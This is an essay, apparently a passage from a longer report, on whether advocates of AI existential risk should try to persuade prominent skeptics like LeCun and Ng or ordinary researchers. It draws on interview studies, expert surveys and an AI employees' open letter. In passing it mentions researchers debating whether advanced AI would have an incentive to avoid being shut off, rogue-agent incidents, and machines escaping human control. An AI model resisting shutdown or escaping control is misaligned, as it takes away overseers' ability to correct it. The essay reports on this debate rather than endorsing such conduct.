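One reason to approach the famous skeptics is their reach. Ng has many students online, and legislators invite LeCun to speak. If either man announced that he had been wrong, doubters would learn more from that than from another warning by Hinton, because nobody would have expected it. Approaching the skeptics is also a chance to correct their mistakes, as Aaronson did in 2023 when he corrected LeCun's claim about Bengio's and Hinton's views.

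Attempts to persuade the skeptics will probably fail. Russell, Bengio and others have argued with LeCun since 2019 without changing his mind about extinction. Public arguments may even harden a skeptic's position. Undecided researchers have published nothing they would need to retract, and it's much easier to get an hour of their time.

### Conversations with ordinary researchers

Hobbhahn (2022), in *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, described between 100 and 200 conversations, mostly with doctoral students, while he was studying in Tübingen, Germany. He found people more open than he had expected. Most thought deliberate misuse was a much bigger problem than accidental harm from a powerful system, but after some discussion they usually agreed that worrying about accidental harm was less crazy than it sounded. They took him less seriously if he opened with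 extinction. They preferred technical questions, such as why neural networks fail in unfamiliar situations, and they trusted research papers more than blog posts.

Professors and postdocs were the most dismissive, although Hobbhahn had spoken to only a handful. He suggested three possible reasons: their status depends on their current field, they greatly outranked him, and they had seen many waves of hype fade. The difference in rank makes his observation harder to interpret, because a professor who dismisses a student might listen to a colleague. But *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* also found that researchers with five years' experience or less were more sympathetic to alignment research.

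Even the academics who agreed with Hobbhahn rarely changed what they worked on. They needed to publish, and they knew moving into AI safety could hurt their careers. He later guessed that fewer than one in ten did anything differently or started spreading the message.

Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, 92 of them chosen from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine learning conferences. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes, according to *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, and Gates recruited participants by cold email and paid them. The researchers were split on whether highly intelligent systems would have an incentive to avoid being shut off. The most common objections were that nobody would design a system's objective that way, and that people or other AI systems would oversee it. LeCun had made both objections to Russell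 in 2019.

Five or six months later, 51% of the participants said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. These are self-reports, and a lasting effect needn't mean greater worry. Still, the 97 interviews took about 50 minutes each, or roughly 80 hours in total. The median skeptic in the 2023 forecasting experiment spent about that long on it, and the skeptics hardly changed their views. If the 15% applies to all 97 researchers, Gates got about 15 of them to do something new at work, or one for every five or six hours of conversation. That leaves out time spent finding participants and preparing, and some of the actions may have been small.

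The results may also be out of date. In early 2022, only 41% of the participants had heard of AI alignment, and those who had never thought about when human-level AI might arrive seemed the most likely to revise their estimates. By the autumn of 2026, few AI researchers can have missed the argument, and people are probably less likely to change their minds in a later conversation about it than in their first.

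### A comparison with invented numbers

Suppose a proponent has 200 hours. Let h be the hours needed for each person, p the chance that the person changes their mind, and n the number of other people who then change theirs as a result. The expected number of changed minds is

(200 ÷ h) × p × (1 + n)

All the inputs in this table are invented, though the two hours per researcher allow time to arrange and conduct an interview like Gates's.

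| | One famous skeptic | Ordinary researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per person (h) | 200 | 2 |
| People reached | 1 | 100 |
| Chance of changing each mind (p) | 1% | 10% |
| Others who follow each convert (n) | 1,000 | 1 |
| Expected changed minds | about 10 | 20 |

On these numbers the researchers are the better choice, but small changes to the assumptions can reverse that. If the skeptic would bring along 3,000 people instead of 1,000, the first column rises to 30. If ordinary researchers have already heard the arguments and only 3% change their minds, the second column falls to 6. A lower chance of converting the skeptic would instead strengthen the case for the researchers. At one in a thousand, the first column falls to 1.

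The proponent can estimate the hours fairly well and learn the success rate with ordinary researchers by talking to a few dozen of them. The skeptic's influence is much harder to estimate. A skeptic who would bring along 100 people needs a 20% chance of converting to match the 20 minds in the second column. One who would bring 1,000 needs a 2% chance, and one who would bring 10,000 needs only 0.2%. So the choice depends mostly on how many people would change their minds *because* LeCun or Ng did. That number must be far smaller than their audiences, since a student can learn to train neural networks from Ng without adopting his views on extinction.

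The chance of converting a skeptic is also uncertain. If 20 independent attempts had failed, the success rate could still be as high as 15% by the 3/n rule of thumb. In practice the attempts weren't independent, because mostly the same people kept making mostly the same arguments.

A public argument also reaches onlookers, whom the formula leaves out. If 1,000 people watch and a net 2% of them move towards the proponent, that's another 20 people, even if the skeptic doesn't change their mind. But onlookers can also move towards the skeptic on net, as they did by a few points in the Munk vote.

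The choice also depends on how much time is left. A doctoral student may need ten years to gain any influence over a laboratory or a law. A proponent who expects dangerous AI around 2050 can wait that long, but one who shares Coxon's fear of a catastrophe before 2030 has more reason to approach people who already have power, including the skeptics.

### What the wider field believes

Surveys give some idea of how many researchers follow the skeptics on this question. AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group, surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues about the future of AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*.

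*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 round of their survey, which 2,778 researchers answered that October. Asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, the median researcher said 5%. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. That same month, LeCun told Tegmark that few of his academic colleagues believed in doomsday. He could be right if he meant that few *expected* it, but a large share of respondents, unlike him, didn't think the risk was negligible.

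AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 and published it in 2026. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the researchers' expectations in its title as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median answer to the extinction question had risen to 10%. The rise is less dramatic than it sounds because people usually answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few respondents change their answers. The mean rose by less, from 16.2% to 18.3%.

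Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers put the chance of extinction at 1% or less, while another quarter put it at 25% or more. But if most researchers took their view from LeCun or Ng, the median would not be 10%. This suggests that the two men influence their colleagues on this subject much less than their fame would imply. The researchers at 1% or below are the most likely to be following them, but they may have reached that view by themselves.

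Hinton and Bengio are the closest thing to a test of what happens when eminent researchers change their minds. Between the survey's 2022 and 2023 rounds, researchers' estimate of when there would be an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2059 to 2047, the largest shift in the series. Hinton and Bengio spoke out during that period, but researchers were also trying ChatGPT and GPT-4 for themselves. The survey can't separate the two causes, and Bengio himself credits the products.

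The low response rate limits this evidence. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for the 2024 round and received 2,052 replies, about 10%. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, Manning's "large, quiet majority" could be among the other 90%. But AI Impacts thinks its sample has too few people from the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to and may be more worried than academics.

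The answers also predate the rogue-agent incidents of 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a newer poll by the news site Cybernews, from early October 2026. Nearly 40% of the 103 researchers polled wanted the development of the most advanced AI to slow down. In the AI Impacts survey, 34% had preferred a slower pace. With 103 people, the margin of error is at least nine points, so the difference could easily be chance.

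Proponents who want a slowdown face a further problem, because many researchers who accept that the risk is substantial don't want one. In the 2024 round, 51% put the chance of extinction or a comparable loss of power at 10% or more, but as many people wanted faster progress as wanted slower. Even if everyone who wanted slower progress was in that 51%, 17% of researchers put the risk at 10% or more and didn't want a slowdown. More safety research had much wider support, at 72%.

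Most researchers also worry more about other harms. Eighty-three percent were substantially or extremely concerned about AI-generated falsehoods, compared with 46% about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio cites a separate study of more than 4,000 researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The field's priorities therefore look closer to Mitchell's than its probability estimates suggest.

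### Finding people who are undecided

A proponent who advertises a public talk may not reach many undecided people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a version of the AI Impacts question to the audience of an event at Harvard University. Before the event began, the typical answer was already between 40% and 60%. The wording was slightly different, and two years of AI progress separated the surveys, but the answers were probably so high mainly because people who already worry about AI are more likely to attend an event about it.

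Cold emails like Gates's reach a more typical group, but they require paying strangers for their time. They are also a better way to measure success, because if half of a friendly audience leaves a talk alarmed, that half may have been alarmed before it.

### Treating people as targets

The formula above counts converts, and researchers have reason to resent that. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of neural networks at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion of the alignment community to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, made a related complaint in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, saying that scientific claims have to be falsifiable precisely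 so that they don't resemble religious ones. A proponent who has already decided what the other person should end up believing isn't investigating the question with them.

The formula also counts a convert as a gain even if the proponents are wrong. Suppose they have a 60% chance of being right, and that spreading a false view does as much harm as spreading a true one does good. A convert is then worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, a fifth of what the proponents think. They could answer that overlooking a real danger is far worse than preparing for an imaginary one. Whether that is true depends on how much harm the preparations would do, which is part of their disagreement with Ng.

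Hobbhahn at first tried to convince people, but this made most conversations feel like failures and left him less willing to consider criticism. So he came to prefer explaining why some people worry and letting listeners draw their own conclusions. He also learned from listeners who knew of academic research relevant to AI safety that he had never come across.

Proponents have a reason to talk to the leading skeptics even if they have no chance of converting them. If the argument for existential risk has a mistake, LeCun or a philosopher like Thorstad is more likely to find it than a first-year student. Such a conversation would work better in private, focused on one step of the argument. LeCun's guardrails and Ng's three probabilities would be good places to start, because both men have written these ideas down in enough detail for someone to check them.

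Saphra's complaint about proselytizing also applies to LeCun and Ng, because they campaign publicly for their view, although Ng at least began by asking for arguments.

### The employees' letter

Employees of the companies that build the most advanced AI are another possible audience. In July 2026 a large group of them published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks, and that the world lacked the tools to deliberately slow AI development across the whole frontier, according to Information Age's *'Superhuman' AI agents are actively stealing your data*.

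*Pacing the Frontier*, by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), reproduces the list of signatories as of 28 July. The list had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic six weeks later. Information Age put the total at more than 1,250.

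Neither LeCun nor Ng seems to have responded to the letter, but both kept rejecting the case for alarm that autumn. Their opposition evidently didn't stop more than a thousand people in the industry from asking for a way to slow it down. A proponent who expects dangerous AI soon might reasonably address these employees rather than students or famous skeptics, because the employees can raise objections inside the companies that would build it.

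The letter is weaker evidence that anyone had changed their mind. Nearly half of the signatories worked at Anthropic, which attracts people who already worry about AI. Like the 2023 extinction statement, the letter commits its signatories to little, since they ask only for an option to slow down. The list doesn't show how many employees read the letter and declined to sign.

None of Meta's leaders signed the 2023 statement, but three years later its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the employees' letter and warned that AI was advancing "at a rate that our society might not be ready for". By then LeCun had left and new people were in charge of AI at Meta, so the change may be due more to hiring than to persuasion.

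### Whether eminent scientists hold back new ideas

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth prevails because its opponents eventually die, not because they come to accept it. Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin tested a version of this claim in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They compared the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with the fields of similar scientists who lived.

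After a star scientist died, their collaborators published less in the field. Scientists who had never worked with the star published about 8% more, and their additional papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and his colleagues concluded that outsiders are reluctant to challenge a field's leader while the leader is alive. For AI, this would suggest making it easier for newcomers to work on safety instead of trying to persuade LeCun. Hobbhahn's advice is similar, since he found that academics responded best when he showed them papers, workshops and problems close to their own research.

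The analogy is loose, though. Azoulay and his colleagues counted papers, and the papers a field publishes can change because new people write them, without anyone changing their mind. Highly cited papers can also be wrong. Experiments in the life sciences can eventually show whether the newcomers' ideas were better, but no experiment yet shows whether a superintelligent machine would escape human control.

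LeCun also has little power to keep anyone out of AI safety. Foundations and AI companies pay for much of the research, and a student who wants an eminent supporter can turn to Hinton, Bengio or Russell. If eminence discourages dissent, theirs could too. A young researcher who thinks the risk is exaggerated might hesitate to say so in a department where Bengio is the most famous professor.
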